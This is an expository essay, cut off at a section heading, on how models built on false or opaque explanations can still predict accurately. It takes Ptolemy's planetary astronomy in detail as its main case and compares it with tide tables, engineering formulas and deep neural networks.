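# Accurate predictions from false explanations: epicycles, tide tables, engineering formulas and deep networks

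## What does it mean to predict well with a false explanation?

Scientists and engineers have often made accurate predictions with models that explained the causes falsely or not at all. The best-known case is the astronomy of Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century AD and calculated where the planets would appear by assuming they moved on combinations of circles around a motionless Earth. The planets do not move this way, but astronomers used his methods for well over a thousand years. Tide tables and many engineering formulas also give accurate predictions without a true account of causes. Philosophers argue over these cases because they bear on how far a theory's success is evidence of its truth. The argument now includes deep neural networks, which can predict protein structures and the weather although their designers cannot fully say what the networks have learned.

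### Prediction, mechanism and explanation

Predictive accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match observations not used to build it. A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit the data it was built from almost perfectly and still predict new data badly, which statisticians call overfitting. They guard against it by setting aside part of the data, the holdout sample, and scoring the model only on that part. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, treats this as the proper measure of predictive power.

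Whether a prediction is accurate enough also depends on its use. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines validation as checking whether a physical quantity lies within some tolerance of the model's prediction, with the tolerance set by the model's intended use. An error of half an hour in the predicted time of high water may ground a loaded ship, though it will not matter to a swimmer.

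A mechanism is the set of parts and processes in the world that produce the observed result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the example of the greenhouse effect, in which sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the warmed Earth radiates in the infrared, and certain gases absorb that radiation and keep the heat in. The mechanism exists whether or not anybody has described it, while a model is a description and can get the mechanism wrong.

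An explanation gives the reason a result came out as it did. Philosophers disagree about what that requires. On James Woodward's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, a causal explanation must let us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions about how the result would change if someone intervened to change the cause. A forecaster can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but pushing the needle down by hand would not change the weather, so the barometer reading predicts the storm without explaining it.

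One might still expect the model with the true explanation to predict best. Shmueli shows why it need not. When statisticians measure error by its square, the error they should expect on a new observation splits into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Prediction error comes from noise, the scatter that no model can remove; bias, the error from giving the model the wrong form; and estimation variance, the error from setting the model's constants using a limited sample. In an invented example, the correct model has no bias but has so many constants to estimate that its variance is 5, while a simpler, false model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. Noise adds the same amount to both, so the false model predicts better, with a total error of 3 plus noise rather than 5 plus noise. Shmueli reports that analysts sometimes improve their predictions by leaving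 out inputs that have a real but small effect.

A team in the contest that Netflix, the film-rental company, opened in 2006 for a better way to predict its customers' ratings found something similar. The team, one of the leading ones, found that facts about the films, such as the actors and the director, could explain some of the customers' behaviour but did not make a well-tuned model more accurate. However, this advantage of false models depends on the data being scarce or noisy. Statisticians quoted by Shmueli point out that with unlimited clean data, searching for the true structure and searching for the best predictor may be much the same.

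### Where a model has earned trust

Most models contain constants whose values the theory doesn't specify. Calibration sets those constants so that the model's outputs match known cases. In Hooke's law, F = −kX, a spring's restoring force F depends on its extension X and its stiffness k, which differs from spring to spring. Measuring how far a known weight stretches the spring gives k, and the formula then gives the force at other extensions. In larger projects, modellers divide their measurements between calibration and validation. Lee, Taddy and Gray, who modelled circuit devices exposed to radiation, describe calibrating on a small representative sample and holding out the remaining points to validate the result.

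A model's range of validity is the set of conditions under which somebody has shown it to predict well. Hooke's law works over some range of extensions, and a spring pulled too far breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a much wider range, but it too fails where general relativistic effects become important. Extrapolation is using a model outside the conditions in which people fitted or tested it. According to the National Academies report, the strength of an extrapolated prediction depends partly on the "nearness" of the available observations to the intended use. That is sensible, but nearness is hard to judge without some idea of what matters to the result.

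Approximations to the sine function illustrate the difficulty. A well-known one, for an angle x in radians, is x − x³/6. The table compares it with the true sine and with another formula, x/(1 + x²/6), which is also close to the sine for small angles.

| x | sin x | x − x³/6 | x/(1 + x²/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4794 | 0.4792 | 0.4800 |
| 1 | 0.8415 | 0.8333 | 0.8571 |
| 2 | 0.9093 | 0.6667 | 1.2000 |
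| 3 | 0.1411 | −1.5000 | 1.2000 |

The cubic approximation to the sine is off by about 0.05 per cent at 0.5. At 3 it gives −1.5, although the true value is 0.14 and no sine is below −1.

Imagine someone who has never heard of sines and has only measurements between 0 and 0.5, accurate to about 0.001. The formulas in all three columns agree within that margin over the whole interval, so the measurements cannot tell them apart. Holding back a third of the readings as a test does not help, because those readings lie in the same interval and all three formulas pass. One formula is exactly right and would remain so at 3 or 300, but its accuracy inside the interval does not distinguish it from the two false ones.

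The user can find out whether the formula works at 2 or 3 by measuring there, or by knowing where the formula came from. The cubic is the first two terms of an infinite series for the sine. The next term is x⁵/120, and by a standard theorem the error is never larger than the size of that term. This bound is 0.00026 at 0.5 but about 2 at 3, which is useless for a quantity that runs between −1 and 1. Knowing the derivation doesn't make the formula more accurate at 0.5, but the user can tell from it, before measuring at 3, that the formula is no good there.

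### Four cases that people run together

"It predicted well and it was wrong" can describe at least four situations. A rough way to separate them is to check whether the user can still calculate without the false or missing part.

Ptolemy used a false mechanism to calculate the positions of the planets. To find Mars on a given date, an astronomer worked out how far each circle had turned by then, so he could not make the prediction without the circles.

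The compilers of early tide tables knew from experience how the time of high water at a port followed the Moon, and they used this pattern to predict tides without relying on an explanation of it. Philosophers call this a purely phenomenal model, which relates inputs to outputs and leaves out the causal structure in between. The National Academies report contains a simple example, the persistence model, which predicts that tomorrow's highest temperature in Norman, Oklahoma, will be the same as today's. The forecast may be wrong, but the model includes no explanation of the atmosphere that could be false.

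In many engineering formulas, the physics is wrong or missing, and the accuracy comes from fitting. An engineer picks a plausible form for the equation, perhaps from a mistaken picture of what happens inside the material, and then calibrates its constants on tests. The formula still works without the picture because the constants compensate for the picture's errors. But they were calibrated under the test conditions, and other conditions may need different constants.

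A false theory can also lead to a correct equation. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel derived equations for how much light a glass surface reflects by assuming that light is a vibration in an elastic ether filling space. Physicists no longer believe in the ether, but they still use his equations. The false assumption appears only in the derivation, so removing it changes none of the predictions, including those for conditions Fresnel never tested.

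Real examples mix these cases. Ptolemy calibrated his circles on observations, so his success is partly that of a fitted formula. The distinctions are still useful because some cases are more surprising than others. A table of a steady pattern can be expected to keep matching that pattern, but it does seem to need an explanation when a false theory leads someone to an equation that is correct for cases he had not looked at. The cases also differ in their risk to the user, since Fresnel's equations are far safer to extrapolate than an engineer's fitted constants.

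### False, approximate, incomplete, opaque

Here, a model is false when it describes parts or processes that do not exist, and approximate when its numerical errors are small enough for the purpose. A model can be both, as Ptolemy's was. It was false about which bodies move but approximately right about where they appear in the sky.

An incomplete model leaves something out, but what it includes is correct. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane, but didn't specify which molecules do this. The philosopher Carl Craver calls it a "mechanism sketch" for that reason, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the opposing view that leaving out detail can make an explanation better. Either way, later researchers can add to an incomplete model, but they have to remove the false part of a false one.

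Opacity is different again, since it concerns the people who use the model. A model is opaque to its users when they cannot follow, in terms they understand, how it gets from input to output. Deep networks are the usual example today.

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to the next layer. The weights are the free constants, and large networks have billions of them. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual way of setting them. Researchers choose the layout of the network and give the weights starting values. They feed in examples with known answers, measure the errors in the outputs, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights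 step by step to reduce the average error. They then try the network on a test set of examples kept out of the training. If it does well, they accept it; if not, they change the settings and train again.

In the terms above, training is calibration on an enormous scale, and the held-out test measures predictive accuracy. Shmueli warns that repeatedly tuning a model against the same measure makes its final score too optimistic. A more serious problem is that researchers often draw the test examples from the same source as the training examples. A good score is then much weaker evidence about examples from elsewhere than about examples from that source, just as a good match between 0 and 0.5 is much weaker evidence about 3 than about that interval.

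People do not know which patterns in the world a deep network's weights encode, a problem Stein and Raidl call prediction opacity. Anyone who has the file can still read every weight and redo all the arithmetic, which is why *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes such networks as structurally transparent although their inner workings elude understanding. Under the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes up, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if, because of the kind of being they are, they cannot know all the elements of it that bear on knowledge. This definition concerns what a person can know about the process, so an opaque network may be right or wrong.

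Ptolemy's model was false but transparent, since anyone with enough geometry could check each step and dispute it. A model can also be opaque and right, or nearly right. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which an inventor presents the emperor Rudolf II with a mechanical neural network to work out the orbit of Mars, which Johannes Kepler described with an ellipse. The paper argues that the machine would learn the orbit's geometry approximately. But Rudolf could not have seen an ellipse by inspecting the gears.

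Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, cite Ptolemy as a warning about networks in brain science. One of their examples is Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments and outperforms classical cognitive models on participants who were not in its training data. Critics have found that in some cases it stays accurate even without the description of the task, by relying on regularities in the sequence of choices, which is not how a person decides. The comparison with Ptolemy is fair but incomplete, because Ptolemy's successors could see the mechanism they rejected, while Centaur's critics had to infer how it worked from its behaviour.

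It can still be reasonable to rely on a method that nobody understands. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that people may establish trust in a method without knowing how it works. Sailors did so with tide tables for centuries. The historical cases are needed to determine what a record of accurate prediction is evidence for. It might support only the expectation that the model will stay accurate under the same conditions, or it might also support the claim that the model has captured some real structure, or even that its mechanism exists. For each conclusion, the cases also need to show how far the evidence supports it and whether the people relying on the model could have known that limit at the time.

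## How did Ptolemy's circles predict the planets, and why did they work?

Ptolemy set out his astronomy around AD 150 in the *Almagest*. The main purpose of its planetary theory was to calculate a planet's longitude on any date. Longitude here means the angle along the ecliptic, the Sun's yearly path through the stars, measured eastward from the Sun's position at the spring equinox. The planets never stray far from the ecliptic, so longitude is most of what an observer needs to find one. Ptolemy dealt with their small movements north and south in a separate and much clumsier theory.

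Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars. At intervals of slightly more than two years, it slows down, stops and moves westward before turning east again. Astronomers call this westward movement retrograde motion. It typically lasts a couple of months, according to Diagonal Argument's blog post *From Kepler to Ptolemy 5* (2024). The middle of each retrograde period comes at opposition, when Mars stands opposite the Sun in the sky. The periods also vary in length and spacing with their position in the zodiac, so Ptolemy had to reproduce two irregularities, one tied to the Sun and the other to the planet's place among the stars.

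### Building the model for Mars

Ptolemy's model of Mars starts with a large circle around the Earth, called the deferent. An invisible point, C, moves around the deferent once every 687 days, the average time Mars takes to circle the zodiac. Mars moves around a smaller circle centred on C, called the epicycle. It goes round the epicycle in the same direction as C goes round the Earth, once every 780 days, the average interval between retrograde spells. On the outer side of the epicycle, the two motions add up and Mars moves forward faster. On the inner side they oppose each other, and if the epicycle is large enough, Mars goes backwards.

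Some arithmetic shows that it is large enough. Take the deferent's radius as 1, so that Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars has a radius of 0.658. C moves 0.524° a day. The line from C to Mars turns by 0.986° a day relative to the stars. (The 780 days count turns relative to the line from the Earth to C, which is itself turning.) At opposition Mars lies directly between the Earth and C, at a distance of 1 − 0.658 from the Earth, so its daily motion in the sky is

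(0.524 − 0.658 × 0.986) / (1 − 0.658) ≈ −0.365°

The minus sign means westward. A modern calculation with Mars and the Earth on circular orbits around the Sun gives about −0.36° a day, so the two circles already produce backward motion at nearly the right speed. The backward motion they produce lasts about 73 days, which agrees with the roughly two months that observers see.

But two plain circles make every retrograde spell identical. To vary them, Ptolemy moved the Earth away from the centre of the deferent. C then appears to move slowly at the far end of the deferent, the apogee, and quickly at the near end, the perigee. To match the changes in Mars's average speed around the zodiac, the Earth has to be about 0.2 of a radius off centre. That also brings C much closer at perigee than at apogee, and the predicted loops are wrong.

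Ptolemy solved this by separating the centre of the circle from the centre of steady motion. He put the deferent's centre only 0.1 from the Earth. The equant, the point from which C appears to move at a constant angular speed, lies the same distance again beyond that centre. C therefore speeds up and slows down along the deferent. The table shows Mars's backward speed, in degrees a day, at the middle of a retrograde spell at each end of the deferent.

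| Model | Near end | Far end |
|---|---|---|
| Earth 0.2 off centre, steady motion about the centre | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Earth 0.1 off centre, steady motion about the equant | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Mars on its true ellipse, the Earth on a circle round the Sun | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Without the equant, Mars should retreat almost four times as fast at the near end as at the far end, but it actually retreats faster at the far end. Halving the offset, so that Earth is 0.1 off centre and the motion is steady about the centre, still gives a faster speed at the near end (0.51) than at the far end (0.28). The equant gives the correct order and comes close to the true speeds.

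Evans (1984), in *On the function and the probable origin of Ptolemy's equant*, used the retrograde arcs of Mars to show that the theory needs both the off-centre circle and the equant. Evans suggested that this line of investigation probably led Ptolemy to the equant, though Ptolemy never explained how he arrived at it. Later astronomers disliked the equant because it broke the old rule that heavenly bodies move uniformly about the centres of their circles. According to *The Ptolemaic universe*, a chapter on the history of Greek astronomy, Ptolemy clearly cared more about reproducing the phenomena than about keeping to accepted philosophy.

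### From a date to a position

The model had to be calibrated before anyone could use it. The website MathPages shows that, apart from starting positions, four numbers determine where the planet appears: the two speeds, plus the off-centre distance and the epicycle's radius, both as fractions of the deferent's radius.

The speeds came from long records of the planets' repeated motions. In *Ptolemy's Planetary Mean Motions Revisited*, Jones and Duke trace Ptolemy's rates to statements such as that Mars completes 37 turns of its epicycle in 79 years and about three days. The basic periods were Babylonian, and finding them did not require circles. An astronomer could locate the apogee and the off-centre distance from three oppositions, because at opposition the planet lies in the same direction as C, the centre of the epicycle. An opposition can't be used to find the epicycle's size, because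 the radius to the planet then points straight at the Earth. The historian Goddu explains that this calculation needs another observation, about halfway between opposition and the planet's passage behind the Sun.

A user did none of this and hardly any trigonometry, because Ptolemy had tabulated the results. To find the longitude of Mars on a certain date, the user counted the days from the start of Ptolemy's calendar, the accession of the Babylonian king Nabonassar in 747 BC. He then looked up the angles that had built up since then in a table of steady motions and subtracted any complete circles. Suppose this put C 60° past the apogee, as seen from the equant, and Mars 120° around its epicycle.

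He then looked up a correction for the Earth's off-centre position. With Ptolemy's figures for Mars it is −9.4°, which puts C at 50.6° as seen from the Earth. He added the same 9.4° to the angle on the epicycle, making 129.4°, because that angle now had to be measured from a different line. He used another table, with an adjustment for C's distance, to find how far to one side of C the planet would appear, which was 38.4°. The planet would therefore appear 60 − 9.4 + 38.4 = 89.0° past the apogee. Ptolemy placed the apogee of Mars at longitude 115°, so the predicted longitude is 204°.

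Ptolemy later issued the *Handy Tables*, which gave the procedures for computing positions but didn't discuss the models behind them. A careful clerk could have used the tables to find the position of Mars without having heard of an epicycle. The predictions still depended on the geometry, because Ptolemy had used it to calculate the tables.

### What the epicycle stood for

Seen from the Sun, the Earth and Mars each follow a simple path. An observer on Earth sees Mars along the line joining the two planets, and that line is the difference between their positions. In terms of arrows,

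Earth to Mars = (Sun to Mars) − (Sun to Earth) = (Sun to Mars) + (Earth to Sun)

since turning an arrow round changes its sign. Now draw the last sum with the Earth fixed. First lay down an arrow equal to the one from the Sun to Mars, which swings round once in 687 days. At its tip add an arrow equal to the one from the Earth to the Sun, which swings round once a year. The first arrow traces out Ptolemy's deferent and the second his epicycle. Mars's epicycle is the Earth's own orbit, which appears in the motion of Mars because Ptolemy held the Earth still.

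This explains an odd rule in Ptolemy's theory. The line from C to the planet stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the mean Sun, an imaginary Sun that moves at a constant rate. In the worked example, the line from C to Mars points towards longitude 115 + 60 + 120 = 295°, which was the mean Sun's longitude. Ptolemy had to impose the rule separately on Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. In a Sun-centred account, it holds for all three because we observe them from the same moving Earth.

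For Mercury and Venus, the larger arrow is the one from the Earth to the Sun, so the deferent represents the Earth's orbit and the epicycle represents the planet's own orbit. Fitzpatrick (2013) says in *A Modern Almagest* that Ptolemy's circles have a clear physical meaning and are not just a clumsy way to keep the Earth stationary. If so, the ratio of the small circle to the large one should match the ratio of the smaller orbit to the larger.

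| Planet | Ptolemy's ratio, epicycle to deferent | True ratio of the two orbits |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.375 | 0.387 |
| Venus | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Mars | 0.658 | 0.656 |
| Jupiter | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Saturn | 0.108 | 0.105 |

Ptolemy had measured the proportions of the solar system without knowing it. He could not have derived them from his theory, because nothing in it connects the size of one planet's circles with the size of another's. Doubling the size of both a planet's circles doesn't change its direction, so he gave every deferent a radius of 60 units. If he had instead assumed that all the outer planets' epicycles were the same size, he would have put Mars at 1.52 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which is correct to two decimal places.

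Ptolemy estimated real distances in a later book, the *Planetary Hypotheses*, where he also assumed that the heavens contain no empty space. He packed each planet's shell against the next and put the outer limit of Saturn at 19,865 times the Earth's radius. *The Ptolemaic universe* points out that this is less than the actual distance from the Earth to the Sun. The same theory could therefore give a ratio correct to three parts in a thousand and a distance that was far too small.

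Ptolemy's model of the Moon is worse, because its error was visible to the naked eye. To get the Moon's longitude right at half moon, Ptolemy brought its epicycle closer to the Earth, which made the Moon's greatest distance about 1.9 times its least. The Moon's apparent width should therefore nearly double, but it actually varies by about 14 per cent. This didn't matter to anyone who wanted only the longitude. Ptolemy's theory was good for predicting directions, but users had no reason to trust it for distances.

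Mars does not move on an epicycle, but the yearly motion in Ptolemy's mechanism is real. It is the Earth's motion around the sun, which he attributed to Mars. The theory's success is therefore much less mysterious than it would be if the mechanism were wholly imaginary.

### Why the equant was nearly right

The translation so far accounts for the two circles but not for the equant, which concerns how a planet's speed changes along its orbit. Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that a planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, a point to one side of the centre. He also found that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps equal areas in equal times. The planet therefore moves fastest when it is closest to the Sun.

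Let e be the eccentricity, which is the Sun's distance from the centre of the orbit divided by half the orbit's longest diameter. Let M be the mean anomaly, the angle the planet would have covered since its closest approach to the Sun if it had moved at a steady rate. Seen from the Sun, the real planet runs ahead of this imaginary one by an amount that depends on M. Leaving out terms in e³ and higher powers, the lead in radians is

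- equant: 2e sin M + e² sin 2M
- ellipse: 2e sin M + (5/4)e² sin 2M

The two formulas have the same leading term, which reaches almost 11° for Mars (e = 0.093). They differ by only a quarter of e² sin 2M, which peaks at about 7.5 arcminutes. (An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes wide.) A simple off-centre circle with the same leading term has 2e² sin 2M as its second term and differs from the ellipse's prediction by up to 22 arcminutes. It also gets the distances wrong, which caused the errors in the loops described earlier.

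Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 4* (2024) shows geometrically why the equant rule and Kepler's area law nearly agree. In the argument, the orbit is a circle, with the Sun a little to the left of the centre and the equant equally far to the right. The planet starts at the extreme right, its farthest point from the Sun. A quarter of a period later, the equant rule puts it directly above the equant, because an observer there sees it turn through a right angle. The planet has not yet reached the top of the circle, so a line from the centre to the planet would have swept a quarter of the circle minus a thin sliver. The line from the Sun sweeps an additional thin triangle, because the Sun is to the left of the centre. The sliver and the triangle have almost the same area, so the line from the Sun has swept very nearly a quarter of the circle, as Kepler's law requires.

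Ptolemy's use of circles instead of ellipses matters little, because he correctly accounted for a larger effect, the Sun's displacement from the orbit's centre. Fitzpatrick notes that this displacement depends on the eccentricity, e, while the orbit's departure from a circle depends on e². In Mars's orbit, the Sun lies more than 9 per cent of a radius off centre, but the orbit is less than half a per cent narrower than it is long.

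*The Ptolemaic universe* gives the equant's error as less than 10 arcminutes even for Mars. That figure holds for the motion as seen from the Sun. At opposition, the Earth is much closer to Mars than the Sun is, so the same displacement covers a larger angle when seen from the Earth. At an opposition near the closest part of Mars's orbit, the angle is more than three times as large, so an error of 7.5 arcminutes can become about 25.

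Ptolemy's epicycles for the outer planets introduce another error. The Sun is off the centre of the Earth's orbit by about 1/59 of the orbit's radius, and the Earth's speed varies. The epicycles leave this out because Ptolemy in effect replaced the true Sun with the mean Sun. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 10* (2025) says this simplification works well enough because the outer planets have much larger eccentricities than the Earth, about 1/10 for Mars, 1/21 for Jupiter and 1/18 for Saturn.

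### How accurate were the predictions?

The observations Ptolemy reports in the *Almagest* agree well with his theory but are poor evidence for it. *Limits of observation and pseudoempirical arguments in Ptolemy’s Harmonics and Almagest* (Jones, 2020) examines two sightings of Venus, in AD 136 and 140, that Ptolemy said he had made himself. In each, he put the planet a small fraction of a degree from a star when it was more than a degree away. Jones concludes that Ptolemy made up the positions to balance two observations by someone else.

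The rates of motion raise a similar doubt. Ptolemy claimed to have derived them from pairs of observations he describes. Jones and Duke found the same rates in an inscription he had put up earlier, when he was still using different values for other constants of Mercury and Saturn. If he had really derived the rates from those observations, they should have changed when he changed the other constants. He seems to have adjusted some of the data to fit numbers he had already chosen, in which case those data would not be an independent test of his model.

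Jones computed planetary longitudes from Ptolemy's models at five-day intervals, over periods of 12 to 64 years in the second century. He compared them with the planets' actual positions, as calculated by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The predicted longitudes were too low by about 1° on average for every planet, mostly because Ptolemy had misplaced his zero point. This error mattered little for finding planets among the stars, because the longitudes in Ptolemy's star catalogue are too low by about the same amount.

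The scatter around that average is more informative. Jones also searched for the apogee, off-centre distance and epicycle radius that made each model fit best, keeping Ptolemy's rates of motion. The error that remains after this adjustment comes mainly from the model's structure, while the error it removes comes from Ptolemy's choice of constants. The table gives the standard deviation of the error, so most predictions fall within twice the figure shown.

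| Planet | Ptolemy's constants | Best-fitting constants |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 0.12° | 0.09° |
| Saturn | 0.24° | 0.07° |
| Mars | 0.38° | 0.31° |
| Venus | 1.07° | 0.73° |
| Mercury | 2.86° | 2.05° |

Ptolemy predicted Jupiter and Saturn very well, with an error of 0.12°, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. Nearly all of Saturn's error came from his constants, chiefly an epicycle about 3 per cent too large. His constants for Mars were already close to the best available. About two thirds of the squared error for Mars would have remained however well he had measured, because his arrangement of circles could not follow the planet any more closely.

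Ptolemy's model of Mercury was a failure, with errors of up to 9°. He put the planet's apogee almost 30° from the best position. He also gave Mercury a special mechanism, a deferent whose centre moves round a small circle, to reproduce observations that were often bad. Jones found that the design Ptolemy used for the other planets, properly fitted, would have reduced the scatter to 1.67°. Adding parts made the predictions worse, as statisticians would now expect of a model overfitted to poor data.

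The Sun and Moon matter too, because people cared about eclipses. Ptolemy took his theory of the Sun from Hipparchus, a Greek astronomer of the second century BC. *The Ptolemaic universe* cites an estimate that Hipparchus's solar longitudes were off by at most about 22 arcminutes. Astronomers of the time could predict the duration of an eclipse about as accurately as they could measure it. Their predictions of when an eclipse would begin were less accurate, and hardly improved until the end of the sixteenth century.

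By around 1500 the planetary predictions had become less reliable. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, compared the leading printed ephemerides, those of Regiomontanus and his successor Johannes Stoeffler, with modern calculations and found that Mars was sometimes as much as 5° from its predicted place. He also recomputed the thirteenth-century Alfonsine Tables, which were then in general use, and found that they were based on plain Ptolemaic theory, with one epicycle and an equant for each outer planet and almost all of Ptolemy's original constants. The positions he calculated from them agreed closely with Stoeffler's.

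Jones's figures suggest that the circles caused only part of the 5° error. With well-chosen constants, the error in Ptolemy's arrangement for Mars stayed within about 1.4° of its average in the second century, and the shapes of the orbits have changed little since. Much of the rest probably came from constants that were slightly wrong from the start or had gone out of date.

Small errors in these constants can have large effects. C circles more than 700 times in 1,350 years, so an error of one part in 250,000 in its speed would put it about 1° out by the end. At an opposition near the perigee, this would appear as almost 4° in the sky. Jones calculates that a 4° error in the apogee can move Mars by up to 2.5°. An ephemeris-maker could have removed much of the error by keeping Ptolemy's geometry and refitting the constants to recent observations.

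He could also have reduced the structural part without giving up circles. *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses*, a theoretical analysis of the circle-based models, concludes that fairly simple changes would have made them accurate enough even for Tycho Brahe's observations, the best made before the telescope. One such change was to use the true Sun instead of the mean Sun.

### What users needed and could check

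Much of the demand for planetary positions came from astrologers, and Ptolemy also wrote a treatise for them. A horoscope depends largely on which of the twelve 30° signs each planet occupies, so an error of 1° matters only when a planet is close enough to a boundary to be put in the wrong sign. The tables were easily accurate enough for this, except perhaps for Mercury.

Other uses required more accuracy. Jupiter gains on Saturn by only about 0.05° a day, so an error of a quarter of a degree in the distance between them moves the predicted date of their meeting by five days, and an error of 1° moves it by almost three weeks. People could check such a prediction without any instrument by watching the gap close on successive nights.

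The naked eye limited how accurately most positions could be measured. Jones puts the error of a carefully selected ancient observation at about a sixth of a degree, or 10 arcminutes. Kepler, as quoted on the website Kepler's Discovery, said that Ptolemy "professed not to go below 10'" in his observations. Ptolemy's scatter was smaller than this for Jupiter and not much larger for Saturn, so an observer would have had trouble finding fault with either. The gap between the equant and the ellipse, as seen from the Sun, was also below the limit, so no ancient observer could have used it to discover Kepler's law.

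The errors for Mars and Venus were larger, and large enough to see. Mercury's were larger still, but it stays so close to the Sun that for long stretches of the zodiac nobody could see it near a suitable star, which made it the hardest planet to check. Mars was easier to check, because a 5° error is ten times the width of the full Moon and Mars is brightest around opposition, when errors in its position look largest. Even so, someone had to compare the sky with the tables and write down the result, and Gingerich reports almost no recorded observations before 1450.

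## Did the circles work only because enough circles can fit anything?

According to a familiar story, astronomers dealt with errors like these by adding epicycles. Whenever Mars strayed from the tables, they put another small circle on top of the last, until the system had dozens of circles and could match any observation but explained nothing. Some writers on artificial intelligence say the same of neural networks and their weights. Krakauer (2026) repeats the story as history in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, an analysis of the test scores of 39 language models. He likens the specialised skills of newer models to epicycles, but thinks extra epicycles need not do harm if there is enough computing power.

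The story is wrong that astronomers kept adding circles, but its mathematical claim, that enough circles can fit anything, is nearly true.

### Did astronomers keep adding circles?

People often say that Ptolemy's system needed 80 circles and that Nicolaus Copernicus, who published his Sun-centred theory in 1543, needed only 34. Gingerich reports that the historian Robert Palter called this the "80-34 syndrome" and traced it as far back as Arthur Berry's *A Short History of Astronomy* (1898). Copernicus himself gave the figure of 34 at the end of an early sketch of his theory. The 80 may come from Girolamo Fracastoro, a contemporary of Copernicus, whose system had 77 or 79 spheres centred on the Earth and no epicycles.

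Copernicus later changed his design, removing six circles from the part that gives longitudes and adding others elsewhere. Gingerich doubts that even Copernicus could have given a definite final total. For a fairer comparison, Gingerich counted only the circles that determine the longitudes of the Sun, Moon and planets. Ptolemy's system needs 15 and Copernicus's needs 18, because Copernicus added small circles to replace the equant, which he had rejected.

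The 1969 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gave a more exaggerated version of the story, in which each planet had 40 to 60 epicycles by the thirteenth century. The impression that the theory was overcomplicated is older than Berry's book. The nineteenth-century historian Whewell complained that people usually saw the theory as "a mass of arbitrary and absurd complication". He thought most of them knew John Milton's line "Cycle in epicycle, orb in orb" and a joke attributed to King Alfonso X of Castile, who supposedly said he could have advised God on a simpler plan.

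The Alfonsine Tables are good evidence against the story. Gingerich recomputed them and found that they use only one epicycle for each outer planet, and that positions calculated from them agree closely with Stoeffler's. The pattern of errors in an ephemeris identifies the tables used to make it, so Gingerich concluded that Stoeffler too had used the plain Ptolemaic scheme. Stoeffler was the most successful ephemeris-maker of his day and would surely have used a better scheme if he had known of one.

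One ephemeris-maker's work doesn't show what all medieval astronomers did, but Husson and Gessner report that the horoscopes and yearly prognostications historians have analysed from the period also show Alfonsine positions. Gingerich also cites a 1464 tract in which Regiomontanus identified faults in a medieval textbook. The tract gives Gingerich the impression that astronomers were only just able to understand Ptolemy again and could scarcely improve on him.

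A few astronomers did add circles. In the fourteenth century, Ibn al-Shatir of Damascus replaced the equant with small extra epicycles, as Copernicus did later. He did this mainly to restore the steady circular motion that the equant had broken, and he was not trying to fit new observations.

### What can enough circles draw?

Mathematicians write steady motion on a circle as ae^(ikt), where t is time, the size of a is the circle's radius and k is its rate of turning. A negative k means that it turns the other way. Putting an epicycle on a circle means adding another term of the same kind, so n circles give the position

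z(t) = a₁e^(ik₁t) + a₂e^(ik₂t) + … + aₙe^(ikₙt)

If all the rates are whole-number multiples of one basic rate, the sum is a Fourier series, the standard way to build a repeating pattern out of simple oscillations.

Hanson, in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960), used this to show how wide a range of paths epicycles can approximate. A finite number of circles can follow any repeating, unbroken path of finite length, staying within any chosen margin of error above zero at all times. Circles can also approximate paths that never exactly repeat but come close enough to repeating.

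Hanson's most surprising example is a square orbit. The first circle has a radius of 1. The second has a radius of 1/9 and turns three times as fast in the opposite direction. The third has a radius of 1/25 and turns five times as fast in the original direction, and the series continues through the odd numbers. Two circles always keep the planet within 7 per cent of a side's length of its correct position on the square, and fifteen keep it within 1 per cent.

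Adding one steadily turning circle nearly reproduces the effect of the equant, which is not itself such a circle. With the deferent's radius taken as 1, the version for Mars places the Earth 0.15 from the deferent's centre and adds a circle of radius 0.05 that turns twice as fast as the deferent. The point C then stays within about 0.005 of where Ptolemy put it. Copernicus used essentially this substitution.

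Hanson's result is about redrawing a known path. The formula for each circle's radius uses the whole path, including any part that the planet has yet to travel. Suppose an astronomer recorded the direction of Mars every day for 780 days, the average time between its retrograde spells. A Fourier series with 780 terms can pass exactly through all these positions, and it could do the same for 780 positions picked at random. But if its basic period is the length of the record, every term returns to its starting value after 780 days, so the series gives Mars's first recorded position again for the day after the last observation. Mars will actually be about 49° further on, on average. Ptolemy's far simpler model would be off by little more than a degree, given well-chosen constants.

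A similar result, the universal approximation theorem, holds for neural networks. George Cybenko proved a version in 1989 for networks with one layer of units between input and output, where each unit has an S-shaped response. With enough units and the right weights, such a network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and it doesn't give the number of units needed. The network's output may be wildly wrong outside the bounded range. It may also be wildly wrong between the training examples, because a network can match a function at every point in a sample without matching it anywhere else. So neither theorem gives any reason to expect good predictions from a model fitted to a limited set of observations.

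### When does a good fit count for little?

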